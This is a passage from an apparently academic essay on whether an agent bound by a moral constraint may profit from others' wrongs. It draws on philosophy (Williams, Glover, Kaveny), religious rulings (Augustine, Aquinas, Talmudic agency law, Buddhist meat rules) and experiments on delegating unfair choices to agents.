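Ord also imagines someone who thinks she may not lie to prevent suffering, but may persuade somebody else to do so. People who know this about her can still believe what she tells them, but they should be careful about what her friends tell them. A constraint with this gap offers less protection, and an agent that orders evictions offers its neighbours almost none. In Ao and Wu's model, choosing the moral AI was informative because it could not defect, and the choice would no longer be informative if the user could hire another AI to defect for her.

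Regular purchases matter to partners who could become victims. A village at the edge of the forest has good reason to fear an agent that buys timber from cleared valleys, while a merchant in a distant city has little. Buying old stock or using the road threatens neither of them. But outsiders can find out fairly easily whether an agent's own staff evict people, and much less easily what its suppliers do. A promise about suppliers may reassure nobody if nobody can check it, which is one reason to favor a narrow rule that an agent visibly keeps.

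### "Someone else would do it"

Buyers with any of these rationales may reply that refusing to buy would change nothing. Williams illustrates the argument with George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George has poor health and small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

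A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams doubts that this is right, and is more confident that it isn't obvious. He thinks that utilitarianism leaves out George's special responsibility for his own actions and that it treats George's opposition to the weapons as just one more preference to add to the total.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to the colleague. In a 1975 paper, also published in Polish translation (Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*), he acknowledged that the argument seems to excuse far too much, since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber. But he thought the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?", fails. A fair version of the question would ask what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally capable person would otherwise take it,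 and in that case nothing much would change.

Glover thinks it is better to look for the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down the job can do something useful instead, which his replacement might not have done. His refusal may make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and he can criticise those who do it without looking like a hypocrite. Similarly, a company that publicly stops buying timber may make the trade less respectable, even if another customer buys the same logs.

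But side effects can also favour accepting. Glover imagines a scientist with a large family, no influence and no prospect of other work, and concludes that when the side effects are too weak, we should accept the argument. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. People who live by this principle avoid doing wrong themselves, but others will probably suffer as a result. Glover compares them to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*, whose angel tries to pull her out of a lake of fire with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of it, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

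Williams had anticipated the charge of self-indulgence. He replied that Jim's reluctance to shoot is more than an unpleasant feeling, because it expresses his belief that shooting would be wrong. Treating it as mere squeamishness assumes that the utilitarian is right. Glover answers that people can examine their moral feelings and reject some of them, as an atheist may reject the guilt he feels about lying in bed on Sunday morning. That seems true, but it doesn't settle whether Jim should reject his reluctance.

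For a buyer, "it would happen anyway" can mean that other customers would buy the timber, or that the company would clear the land even if nobody bought the timber. Pass-through is at or near zero in both cases, but the price behaves differently.

If other customers would step in, the price hardly moves, so the purchase neither causes evictions nor enriches the company, though an agreement among all the customers could still end the evictions. If the company would clear the land regardless, perhaps because it wants pasture for cattle, even a universal boycott would leave the families without homes, but each purchase raises the price and makes the company richer. The claim that the company would clear the land anyway seldom excuses an order, since the company usually goes to that valley because of the order.

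A buyer may also say that its effect is real but too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, yet all hundred go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm to every villager. His argument applies to a buyer whose small purchases add to a large total, but not to one who would in fact be replaced, because the villagers would lose the same number of beans whether or not a replaceable bandit joined the raid.

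### Buying now to reform later

George's colleague also suggests a more ambitious defence. He wants George in the laboratory partly because George would push the research less hard than the other candidate. A constrained agent might similarly argue that it must buy from its rivals to keep the influence it will later use to end the practice.

The argument works only if buying increases the agent's influence. In the ore economy, that was true of a small group buying from competing sellers, but trade reduced the share of a large group. The agent also has to gain the influence before the decisions that matter, and achieve enough with it to make up for the wrongdoing that its purchases cause in the meantime.

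The ore economy gives some idea of how much the extra influence would have to achieve. The group with 60 hours has 22% of all machines if it refuses to buy and 30% if it buys, but its purchases raise forbidden digging from 70 units to 100. Suppose these are yearly figures and there is no growth. Suppose also that the group buys for 20 years, causing 600 extra units of digging, and then tries to abolish the forbidden method, which would otherwise last another 50 years. If the attempt fails and the group stops buying, its rivals will dig another 3,500 units over those 50 years. So buying reduces total forbidden digging only if the extra influence raises the chance of abolition by more than 600/3,500, or about 17 percentage points.

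That is a lot to expect from an eight-point increase in share, unless the increase carries the group past a threshold, such as the number of votes it needs to change a law. The condition is even harder to meet if the group can't give up cheap ore after a failed attempt. In that case, if abolition was impossible without the extra influence, the chance of success with it would have to exceed 42%. Growth helps the argument somewhat, because a small group that refuses to trade keeps losing share while one that buys can hold its position, but waiting longer also means more digging.

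The defence also assumes that the agent will still want to end the practice when it can. After 20 years of buying ore, some of its members will have built their businesses on it. Glover raises a similar problem about a scientist who joins a weapons laboratory intending to work as slowly as he can without losing his job. He would have to deceive his colleagues constantly, and might find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life. His disgust at himself might also undermine the self-respect he needs to act morally at all.

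An agent that promises to reform later could make its promise more believable by giving up some control now. It could sign only contracts that expire on a fixed date, or hand part of its profits to a trust that campaigns against the practice. If it is unwilling to do anything like this, others have little reason to believe the promise.

### Refusing to buy

The agent could instead spend its money elsewhere, even if its refusal doesn't change what the seller does. Mills and Saprai (2018), in *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract*, defend boycotts of this kind as a matter of conscience. They think it is a mistake to justify a boycott only by its effects, because whether a customer may join would then depend on how many others did, and she would need information about the company that customers rarely have. They mention a football fan who stopped supporting his club after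 it signed a player with a record of racist language, though he didn't expect the club to reverse its decision.

They also deny that complicity explains everything about boycotts, since people don't boycott every company that does wrong. Someone who became a vegetarian because of cruelty to animals has a special reason to avoid cosmetics tested on animals, because buying them would be inconsistent with her earlier stand. Serious wrongs such as slavery give everyone a reason to refuse to buy, whatever their earlier commitments.

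Buyers ordinarily need no justification for shopping elsewhere. Mills and Saprai are mainly interested in buyers who have already signed a contract. Suppose an agent agrees to buy timber for ten years and learns in the second year that its supplier evicts people. On their view, the agent may break the contract even if the evictions continue. This shows at most that the agent may refuse to buy, but an agent that is falling behind its rivals wants to know whether refusing is worth the competitive disadvantage.

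One reason buying might defeat the purpose of the constraint is that refusing to buy can show others a commitment to ethical consumption. In *Unethical Consumption and Obligations to Signal* (2015), Lawford-Smith argues that people should show this commitment as a first step towards acting together against unjust labour practices. Buying only ethically made goods is more convincing than saying that one cares about sweatshops, because it is moderately costly.

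The constrained majority in the ore economy could use such a signal, because each member's refusal achieved nothing on its own, while a joint refusal halved forbidden digging. But refusing is a poor signal at first. A member works two hours for ore whether she buys it or digs it herself, so she loses nothing by refusing to buy. Once the members still willing to buy have fewer than 60 hours between them, the price falls to one hour's work. Refusing then becomes informative, because a member who digs her own ore works an hour longer than one who buys it.

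At that point, a member who keeps buying gets cheap ore because the others have stopped. Glover thinks complaining of unfairness makes sense when one person's idleness makes the work harder for everyone else, as when someone stops pushing a car, but not when a supporter of a winning party stays home on election day. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, replies that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. The member who keeps buying seems to act unfairly on either view, since her purchases undo some of what the others gave up ore to achieve.

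### Paying the rival to stop

The money could also pay for a moral trade. Ord gives the example of a vegetarian who pays other people to give up meat. The vegetarian thinks the improvement is worth the price, and the others would rather have the money than the meat.

The two agents in the ore economy have 100 hours each. Without trade, the constrained agent builds 33.3 machines and its rival builds 50. If the rival switched to the clean method, it would build only 33.3, so it would want 16.7 machines as compensation. All forbidden digging would stop, but the constrained agent would be left with 16.7 machines, and its share of the machines would fall from 40% to 25%. If the constrained agent instead bought ore at a price of 1.5, it would keep its 40% share, but its rival's forbidden digging would double from 50 units to 100.

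If the rival instead cares only about its share, it needs just 6.7 machines, because 40 out of 66.7 is the same 60% share it had before. The constrained agent keeps its 40%, and the forbidden digging stops. Two agents who care only about their shares can't both gain by trading ore, but this deal can work if one of them also cares about ending the practice.

In a large market, paying one seller to stop is less effective, since other sellers expand when the price rises. In the million-tonne ore market, where buying a tonne less reduces production by 0.75 tonnes, paying a mine not to dig a tonne reduces production by only 0.25 tonnes. Paying the mine may still be good value, because the payment only has to cover the mine's profit on the tonne rather than its full price.

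The payer also has to trust the seller. Ord distinguishes factual trust, that the other side will do what it promised, from counterfactual trust, that it would not have done so anyway. Inspections, or a deposit the seller loses by cheating, can help with factual trust. Counterfactual trust is harder to secure, because even an honest mine owner may not know what he would have done over the next ten years. Ord suggests keeping agreements short and dealing with people whose character is well known, which rules out many unscrupulous rivals.

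### Extortion

If a rival learns that the agent will pay to save a valley, it can threaten valleys it never wanted. Ord mentions a milder version, in which someone starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. He isn't very worried, because people would stop offering to pay if they thought their offers made things worse overall.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, takes the danger more seriously. Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about moral trade in general, partly because advanced AI might make contracts easier to enforce. But suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. In an ordinary moral trade, both sides are glad that the other was there to trade with, but here Bob will probably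 think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whether or not he pays.

If Bob refuses, Alice may carry out the threat, and on many moral views a small amount of deliberate harm could cancel out a great deal of good. If he pays, he has less left for anything else. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat, which would be another way for scruples to put them at a disadvantage. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they haven't studied the subject in depth and are not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that prevented such threats.

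How vulnerable an agent is to extortion depends on why it has the constraint. Alice has power over Bob because he cares about what happens to the animals, whoever harms them. An agent that cared only about its own acts would ignore her, while one that wants fewer wrongs in total is the easiest to extort. Such an agent could pay rivals to give up only those evictions that would have been profitable without the payment, but it would need to know the rivals' costs, which they have good reason to mislead it about.

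### Writing the constraint down

An agent that has decided what its constraint is for can write the rule to match, adding clauses if it wants to cover procuring the act (getting someone else to do it) and assisting with it. For the timber example, it might adopt the following:

- It will not evict anyone.
- It will not ask, hire or offer to pay anyone to carry out an eviction.
- It will not supply tools, money or information that it knows someone will use to carry one out.
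- It will not buy timber if it knows, or would find out by making reasonable enquiries, that the seller will clear inhabited land to replace what it sells.

The second clause rules out the order, and the fourth rules out most monthly purchases. The agent may still use the road, and it may buy the contents of the abandoned warehouse because nobody will replace them. It may also pay a rival to leave a valley alone, since that isn't payment for an eviction. An agent that bases its constraint on the families' right to the land would need a stricter fourth clause that also covers timber from past evictions.

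The last two clauses depend on what the agent knows, not on what it intends. This makes avoision harder, because the agent can't escape the rule by finding a more respectable motive for the same purchase. The reference to reasonable enquiries also prevents the agent from escaping the rule by buying through an intermediary and choosing not to ask about its methods.

An agent could go further and hold itself responsible whenever its choices could have made a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a constraint this broad would be unworkable, because someone who could save either one drowning person or two others would break it whatever she did. The clauses above avoid this problem because they only prohibit actions, and the agent can always comply by taking none of them.

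Glover is suspicious of long lists of absolute prohibitions because it is often unclear why some acts are on the list and others aren't. Here the rationale explains each clause. An agent that cares only about its own intentions needs only the first two, plus a ban on helping with evictions that it wants to happen. One that wants its neighbours to feel safe probably needs all four, and the fourth is likely to cost it the most.

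## Religious rulings on profiting from acts forbidden to oneself

Religious authorities have written clauses like these for centuries, because believers have usually lived beside people who don't keep their rules. The authorities had to decide whether a believer could hire, borrow from or buy from someone who did things the believer was forbidden to do. A reader who rejects the religion has no reason to defer to its rulings, but much of the reasoning can hold without the religion.

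### Making use of another person's sin

In 398 a Christian landowner named Publicola wrote to Bishop Augustine (*Letter 46*) about hired guards. On Rome's African frontier, landowners hired barbarians to guard their crops, and travellers hired them as carriers. The barbarians first swore by their own gods, in front of a Roman officer, to be faithful. Publicola regarded the oath as a mortal sin and worried that it polluted the employer, the crops and even the money from selling them. He pointed out that the oath was a real part of the bargain, even though the guards also received wages.

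In *Letter 47*, Augustine replied that a man who swears by false gods commits one sin if he keeps his word and two if he breaks it. Keeping the promise is therefore no sin, and an employer who relies on it for a lawful purpose shares in the guard's good faith, not his idolatry. Augustine added that peace throughout the provinces rested on such oaths, so if they polluted everything they protected, a Christian could hardly find anywhere on earth to live. Budolfson's point about oil has the same form.

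The permission had limits. A Christian is guilty if he knowingly lets someone take grain from his threshing floor for a pagan sacrifice when he could prevent it. If he couldn't prevent it, or only finds out afterwards, he may use the rest of the grain. A starving traveller who finds food in an empty temple should refuse it if he is certain that someone offered it to the idol. This last ruling is stricter than the reasoning about oaths would suggest, since the sacrifice is over and nobody is there to be encouraged by the meal.

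Augustine treated the question of whether an employer may ask for the oath as separate. He admitted that it would have perplexed him without the examples of Isaac and Jacob, who accepted oaths from pagans. The thirteenth-century theologian Aquinas was firmer in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation). He cited Augustine's letter but held that inducing a man to swear by false gods, unlike accepting his oath, is a sin. He applied the same distinction to loans.

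Usury meant charging for a loan of money. Aquinas thought it unjust because money, like wine, is gone once used. A merchant who charged once for the wine and again for drinking it would be selling the same thing twice, and Aquinas thought a lender who wanted interest as well as his money back was doing much the same. He therefore held that nobody may persuade a man to lend at interest. But he allowed someone in need to borrow from a professional usurer who is already willing to do so. The borrower wants only the loan, which is good, and the usurer adds the sin out of his own malice. Aquinas compared the borrower to a man who saves his life by showing robbers where his property is.

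That comparison limits how far the ruling applies to outsourcing, because the borrower and the robbed man are victims of the wrongs they make use of, whereas a timber buyer makes use of a wrong done to somebody else. Aquinas's ruling on savers is closer to the outsourcing case. A person may deposit money with a usurer for safe keeping if the usurer has other means of practising usury. If the usurer has no other means, or if the depositor hopes to earn more because of the usury, the depositor shares the guilt. The second of these conditions applies whether or not the deposit enables the usury, and it seems to describe an agent that buys from unscrupulous rivals to keep up with them.

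It is also easier to show that one usurer is "ready" than that a whole trade is. A professional usurer will lend to someone else if one customer stays away, but the number of professional usurers depends on customers continuing to borrow.

### Cooperating with evil and appropriating it

Catholic theologians later developed a system for judging contributions to other people's sins, which Kaveny (2000) explains in *Appropriation of Evil*. A person cooperates formally if she intends the wrong, as an end or as a means, and this is never permissible. She cooperates materially if she contributes without intending it. Whether material cooperation is permissible depends on factors including how far her act overlaps with the wrongdoer's, how close it is in time, place and causation, and whether he could manage without her. The gravity of the wrong also matters, as do her own losses if she refuses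 and the risk that her example will lead others astray.

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant was allowed to carry a ladder or open a window for a master who was about to commit rape. Nothing in the case suggests that the servant's refusal would have stopped the crime. Kaveny infers that his help was too close to the crime to be permissible.

But the system was designed for people who help with a wrong. Kaveny argues that a woman who buys a cheap dress sewn by exploited children has a different problem, because she is using the results of a wrong. Kaveny calls this appropriation of evil. In its worst form, ratification, the user adopts the wrongdoer's act as her own, which is the moral equivalent, Kaveny writes, of "using someone else to do the dirty work". Kaveny's test is whether the user treats the act as one she would have done herself, given the opportunity or the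 need. A constrained agent passes if it would go without timber rather than evict anyone, but fails if it merely doesn't want to be seen evicting people.

Even without ratification, Kaveny sees a danger to the user's character. A wrong starts to look better once it becomes useful, and people deceive themselves about what they would do to stop it. She imagines an undertaker who sets up near Al Capone's headquarters because he expects plenty of funerals. He doesn't want the murders, but he may too easily persuade himself that he would turn Capone in if he could. In another of her examples, a wounded soldier escapes by following a comrade who breaks every rule of war to clear the way. If the comrade began to have doubts, the soldier would find it very hard to encourage them. Someone who plans to buy ore now and abolish the forbidden method later faces the same danger.

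Kaveny denies that the undertaker intends the murders, because he has no influence over them and people cannot intend what they know they cannot affect. This argument works less well for shopping, because a buyer has some influence, measured by pass-through. Most purchases therefore probably involve both cooperation and appropriation. Kaveny allows for mixed cases, such as a sick woman whose husband has stolen medicine for her and whose accepting it could encourage him to steal again.

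In a footnote, she also makes a distinction relevant to regular trade. Researchers who use tissue from abortions they cannot influence don't intend those abortions. But if their contract requires a clinic to supply a certain number of fetal remains each year, they might intend that the clinic perform at least that many abortions.

Using the results of wrongdoing is also harder to justify the more closely the user's aims match the wrongdoer's. Kaveny thinks it extremely difficult to justify using data from Nazi experiments, even though this can no longer help the Nazis, because modern researchers want what the experimenters wanted. Fetal tissue is only a by-product of abortion, which makes it easier for researchers to keep a moral distance, but abortion continues and they may come to depend on it. Budolfson judged the use of Nazi medical knowledge less harshly because, unlike Kaveny, he assumed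 there was now another way to get it.

The Vatican has ruled on a case of this kind. Some Covid-19 vaccines relied on cell lines that scientists had grown from the tissue of two fetuses aborted in the previous century. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Note on the morality of using some anti-Covid-19 vaccines* (2020) permitted Catholics to take these vaccines when they could not get one without this history. The Congregation used the older category of material cooperation, classing the patient's connection with the abortions as remote and passive. It held that the duty to avoid such cooperation does not apply when there is a grave danger, such as the otherwise uncontainable spread of a serious disease.

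The permission assumed that patients remained opposed to abortion, and the Congregation urged companies and health agencies to provide vaccines that raised no such problem. People who refused the vaccines on grounds of conscience had to do their utmost by other means to avoid infecting others. *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered*, an essay on the wider tradition, asks for more than opposition in principle, contrasting the tradition's tolerance of material cooperation with a call for concrete steps to reduce the suffering of vulnerable people.

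Cell lines keep multiplying, so making another dose of vaccine requires no further abortion. Taking the vaccine is therefore more like buying the contents of the abandoned timber warehouse than like buying a shipload of timber every month. To justify regular purchases in the same way, an agent would have to show that it had no ethical supplier, that it sincerely opposed the practice, and that falling behind its rivals would be as dangerous as a pandemic.

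### Sending someone else

Jewish law usually treats an agent's act as if the person who sent him had done it himself. The rabbis of the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic debate, made an exception for sins, which Hadran's *Kiddushin 42* translates as "there is no agency for transgression". If a man sends a competent adult to set a fire, only the agent is liable for the damage. The rabbis reasoned that the agent had conflicting instructions from God and the sender, and should have obeyed God.

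This rule settles who is liable in a human court, but it doesn't permit anyone to outsource a sin to an agent. Someone who sends a child to set a fire, for example, is exempt in human courts but still liable under the laws of Heaven. In a dispute translated by Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the majority exempted a man who orders a killing, while Shammai the Elder held him liable because the Bible blames King David for a death that he arranged through others. According to OU Torah's *Kiddushin*, on one interpretation both sides agreed that the man must answer to Heaven and disagreed only about the extent. Weber reports in *From the Daf* that the twelfth-century jurist Maimonides considered anyone who hires a killer to be a murderer who deserves death at the hands of Heaven.

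Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia Daf 10b* describes two rabbis' different limits on the exemption. Ravina thought it protects the sender only if the same prohibition binds the agent, while Rav Samma thought it protects him whenever the agent is free to refuse. They would disagree about a priest who sends an ordinary Israelite to betroth a divorced woman on his behalf. Priests may not marry divorced women but other men may, so Ravina would hold the priest liable. Rav Samma would not, because the Israelite could have refused. Dafyomi.co.il records that later authorities disputed which view is law.

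Ravina's view poses a problem for the outsourcing proposal. A constrained agent looks for a supplier who is not bound by its rule, but Ravina holds the sender responsible in that case, presumably because nobody else has done anything wrong. The result is different when the supplier is bound by a rule and ignores it. A timber company that drives families off their land is ignoring a prohibition that binds everyone, so on Ravina's view the company, not its customer, would be liable.

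Another limit on the exemption fits this customer better. Siegel's *Shelichut le-Dvar Aveira and the Heter Mekhira* explains that the Tosafot, medieval commentators, held the sender responsible if the agent didn't know that the act was a sin. The Rema, a sixteenth-century authority, extended this to an agent who was known to commit the sin without qualms. On this reasoning, the sender is exempt because he can expect his agent to obey God, which nobody expects of a hardened offender. Others rejected the extension, including the Shakh, who, according to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira*, thought the exemption rested on biblical verses and not on this argument. If the Rema was right, an agent that hires a rival for the rival's lack of scruples loses the exemption.

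Siegel also discusses people who benefit from an arrangement they think is wrong. Biblical law restricts farming on Jewish-owned land in Israel every seventh year. Israel's Chief Rabbinate gets around this by formally selling the land to non-Jews for the year, but some Jews believe that such a sale is itself a sin. The Chazon Ish, a leading authority, ruled that they may not rely on the sale even after the Rabbinate has made it, because a person cannot have an agent for a transgression and so, in his view, no sale has taken place. Siegel thinks they may rely on it, because the Rabbinate sincerely believes that the sale is permissible and a critic can therefore regard it as an agent acting in honest error. This reasoning does not apply to customers of a company that knows it is doing wrong.

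### Sabbath work

The Sabbath is a clear case of a rule that binds the customer but not the worker, since Jewish law does not require non-Jews to rest. The Mishnah, a rabbinic code from about 200 CE, lets a Jew use the light of a lamp that a non-Jew lit on the Sabbath for his own use, but not if he lit it for the Jew. The same rule applies to water he draws for animals and to a gangway he puts up to leave a ship.

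The Talmud adds a refinement that anticipates pass-through. A lamp that lights a room for one person can light it for a hundred, so another user causes no extra work. But a man gathering grass for his animals might gather more if he knows a Jewish acquaintance needs some, so the acquaintance may not use the grass.

A Jew may not ask a non-Jew to do forbidden work on the Sabbath either, except in certain cases such as serious illness. Maimonides explained this as a precaution, because people who got used to asking would take the Sabbath less seriously and end up working themselves. This is close to Kaveny's worry about character. If a non-Jew does the work for a Jew anyway, the Jew must wait after the Sabbath for as long as the work would have taken before benefiting from it. Maimonides thought this would remove the temptation to ask, because the Jew would gain nothing. In the ore economy,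 a similar rule would make the constrained group give up the hour it saves on every unit it buys, and so lose the whole competitive benefit of trade.

Under a fixed-price contract, however, a Jew may give clothes to a non-Jewish launderer before the Sabbath and pay for the job rather than the day. The launderer decides when to wash them, and if he chooses the Sabbath, he does so for his own convenience. Later codes rule out a deadline that he could meet only by working on the Sabbath. The same reasoning would let an agent pay a company for each load of timber and leave the method to the company, but only if the company could realistically deliver the timber without evicting anyone.

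### Stolen goods and meat

Jewish law is much stricter about buying from thieves. In *Genevah Chapter 5*, part of his law code, Maimonides called it a severe sin, because a thief who found no buyers would not steal. In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Robbery and Lost Property 5*, he also banned buying from robbers and forbade anyone to benefit from an object she knows for certain to be stolen, even if she pays nothing for it and even after its owner has given up hope of getting it back. She may not ride a stolen animal, for example.

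Aspaqlaria's *Qitzur Shulchan Arukh* (2010), a translation of a popular digest of Jewish law, includes a reply to the replacement argument. The thief could take his goods to a place where nobody recognises them, but that is harder, so a nearby buyer still encourages him. The digest also allows someone to buy stolen goods in order to return them to the owner for the price she paid, provided that the owner could not have recovered them himself.

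Buyers seldom know that goods are stolen, so the rabbis also made rules about suspicion. Sefaria's *Mishna, Bava Kamma 10:9* forbids buying wool, milk or kids from shepherds, who could easily be selling their employers' property. It allows people to buy eggs and chickens anywhere, but forbids buying anything from a seller who asks the customer to keep it hidden. These rules require reasonable enquiries but little effort, since a buyer has to investigate only the trades where theft is likely.

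Nefesh's *When Stolen Waters Are Not So Sweet* reports a disagreement over whether one may buy a sweater that a thief has made from stolen wool. One authority forbade it because the sale encourages theft just as much as a sale of the wool would. Another permitted it because the sweater is a wholly different object. Only the first view would do much to restrict purchases in a supply chain where tainted ore reaches the buyer as part of a machine.

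Early Buddhist texts contain a more permissive rule. In the *Jivaka Sutta*, the physician Jivaka asks the Buddha about rumours that he eats meat from animals killed for him. The Buddha answers that a monk may eat meat unless he has seen, heard or suspected that someone killed the animal for him. Anyone who kills an animal for a monk acquires bad karma in several ways, beginning with the order to fetch it.

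Monks live on what people give them, which may include meat, but their code stops a healthy monk from asking for it. They therefore have little effect on demand, though a household that feeds monks every day will presumably buy more food. The rule is stricter for sellers. Another early text lists meat among five things that lay followers should not trade in, along with weapons, human beings, intoxicants and poison.

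These texts don't settle what a lay customer may buy. The *Lankavatara Sutra*, a later Mahayana Buddhist scripture, settles it by rejecting the monks' exception. It argues, much as Maimonides did about theft, that if nobody ate meat, nobody would kill animals to supply it.

### Rules for members and bans on wronging others

The Sabbath rulings protect an observance and the people who keep it, so a delay or a well-drafted contract can satisfy the rulings. A non-Jew who washes clothes on a Saturday wrongs nobody. Theft is different because it has a victim regardless of the contract. The digest states that the ban on theft binds non-Jews too, even when they steal from one another, and in *The Laws Pertaining to Theft* Maimonides required a thief to repay Jews and gentiles alike.

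Usury has been treated both as forbidden only to some people and as wrong for everyone. Deuteronomy forbade Israelites to charge one another interest but let them charge foreigners. Aquinas regarded this permission as a concession meant to stop greedy lenders from preying on their fellow worshippers. He held that charging anyone interest is wrong, because we should treat every man as a neighbour. A foreigner who lent to an Israelite at interest might have done nothing wrong under the older rule, but Aquinas would have considered him a sinner.

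Exploitation, deception and appropriation wrong people outside the group that keeps the rule, so the rulings on theft are a better guide to these acts than the rulings on the Sabbath. The other permissive rulings also concern people in a different position from a timber buyer. The monk doesn't pay for his meat, the borrower is the victim of the usury, the vaccine needs no new abortion, and the guard's oath harms no third person. The rulings are also not all independent evidence, since Aquinas built on Augustine.

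Someone who buys timber every month may be able to say truthfully that the company evicted nobody at the buyer's request and was already in the business before the buyer came along. That might satisfy the Buddha's test for monks and Aquinas's test for borrowers, but it doesn't answer Maimonides's objection that such purchases encourage theft. A buyer who hoped to profit from the evictions would also fall under Aquinas's ruling on deposits.

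## Experiments on delegating wrongdoing to people and machines

Maimonides thought that people who got used to asking others to work on the Sabbath would take the day less seriously, and Kaveny thought that people deceive themselves about wrongs they profit from. Economists and psychologists have tested similar predictions about behaviour. In their experiments, they test whether people who hesitate to do something selfish or dishonest will get someone else to do it, and whether others then blame them less. The wrong is usually an unfair split of money or a false report, and the sums are usually small.

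### Hiring an agent

Many of these experiments build on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money with another person who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would keep it all, but many people give some away.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, added agents to the game. In three laboratory experiments, principals (the people with the money) repeatedly either decided how much to share or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing.

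Competition among agents can produce this result even if no principal asks for it. Suppose three agents looking for work give recipients £3, £2 and £1 out of every £10. Principals who want more money move to the third agent, and the other two have to give less if they want their customers back. A principal who would be embarrassed to hand over nothing herself only has to pick the agent who earned her the most last time. Similarly, someone who always buys the cheapest timber never has to mention evictions, because companies that save money by evicting people will win her business.

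In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) summarise the usual explanation as diffusion of responsibility. The principal feels less responsible because someone else made the decision, and the agent feels he is just carrying out orders.

But delegation doesn't always hurt recipients. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let principals choose in each round whether to divide the money themselves or pass the decision to an agent. Principals kept the decision nearly half of the time, and recipients then got less than they did from agents or in an ordinary dictator game, where nobody can delegate. Principals who delegated in most rounds gave away more on average than those who seldom delegated. The greedier principals seem to have kept the decision for themselves.

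These results may be compatible. Hiring an agent is attractive to a selfish principal if she can pick one with a record of keeping everything, but she is safer deciding for herself if she can't predict what the agent will do. An agent that outsources to compete chooses its suppliers for what they deliver, so it is probably more like Hamman and colleagues' principals.

Szymczak (2026), in *Delegated social responsibility*, tested the common worry that managers will be generous to outsiders at the owner's expense. In her experiment, a principal offered an agent a flat wage and set targets that nobody could enforce. The agent then chose how hard to work and how much to transfer to or from a third party. Principals set ethically constrained targets and offered wages that followed standards of fairness. Yet on average, agents took money from the third party. Agents with more prosocial traits did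 not give more, but they did earn higher total returns, which Szymczak interprets as a kind of loyalty.

The principals had some scruples and expressed them, but the third party still lost money on average. Similarly, suppliers may still harm others after a buyer asks them to behave well, particularly if the buyer doesn't check.

### Who gets the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether people delegate to avoid blame, and whether doing so works. They ran seven versions of a four-player game with 920 students in Zurich. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for two receivers. In most versions, A could also leave the choice to B, who then had to choose. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the other players. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs.

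When A chose the unfair split directly, receivers punished A by deducting an average of 4.27 points. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, receivers deducted only 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. A players seem to have anticipated this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56% did when receivers could. Delegating also earned A the most, an expected 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

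In a version with ten rounds, receivers continued to blame mainly B even as they gained experience. A players learned to delegate more, from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

Delegation changed who got the blame more than it changed the outcome. When receivers could punish, the split was unfair in 39% of groups if A could delegate and in 38% if A couldn't. Without punishment, the figures were 80% and 65%, but with about 35 groups in each version, that gap could be chance. Unlike the principals in Hamman and colleagues' experiments, A could not choose among competing agents, and only about 40% of the B players who got to decide chose the unfair split. This suggests that competition among agents causes much of the harm to recipients, while delegating to any agent is enough to shift the blame, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

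Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that predicts the punishments better than theories based on unequal outcomes or on bad intentions. It asks how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. Let α be the fraction of A players who choose the unfair split themselves, δ the fraction who delegate, and β the fraction of B players who choose unfairly when they get the chance. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is α + δβ. If A delegates, it becomes β, and if B then chooses the unfair split, it becomes 1. A's share of the responsibility is A's part of the total increase:

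(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ)

This comes to about 2% with the frequencies in the main version of the game, because delegating hardly changed the probability. Receivers were harsher on A than that. About a quarter of the points they took from the two players came from A.

But when everyone knows that B will choose the unfair split (β = 1), the measure gives A all of the responsibility, because delegating already makes that split certain. A constrained agent that picks a supplier for its lack of scruples is close to this case, so on this measure, delegating should not protect it from responsibility.

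Delegating a selfish choice may protect people from punishment. In the experiment in *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, delegating ruled out a fair outcome. Punishers still took less from dictators who were selfish through an intermediary than from those who were selfish directly, and they took more from the intermediary. The dictators who used an intermediary also earned more.

Delegating protects the principal less when nobody else can be blamed. In another version of the Zurich game, A could leave the decision to a die roll with a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. When the roll produced that split, receivers took 2.98 points from A, more than twice as much as when B chose it, but less than the 4.64 they took when A chose it directly. Limiting A's choices had a smaller effect on A's punishment. When A could only be fair or delegate, so that delegating was the worst thing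 A could do, receivers took 1.53 points from A instead of 1.31, a difference that could be due to chance, and 2.85 from B instead of 3.96.

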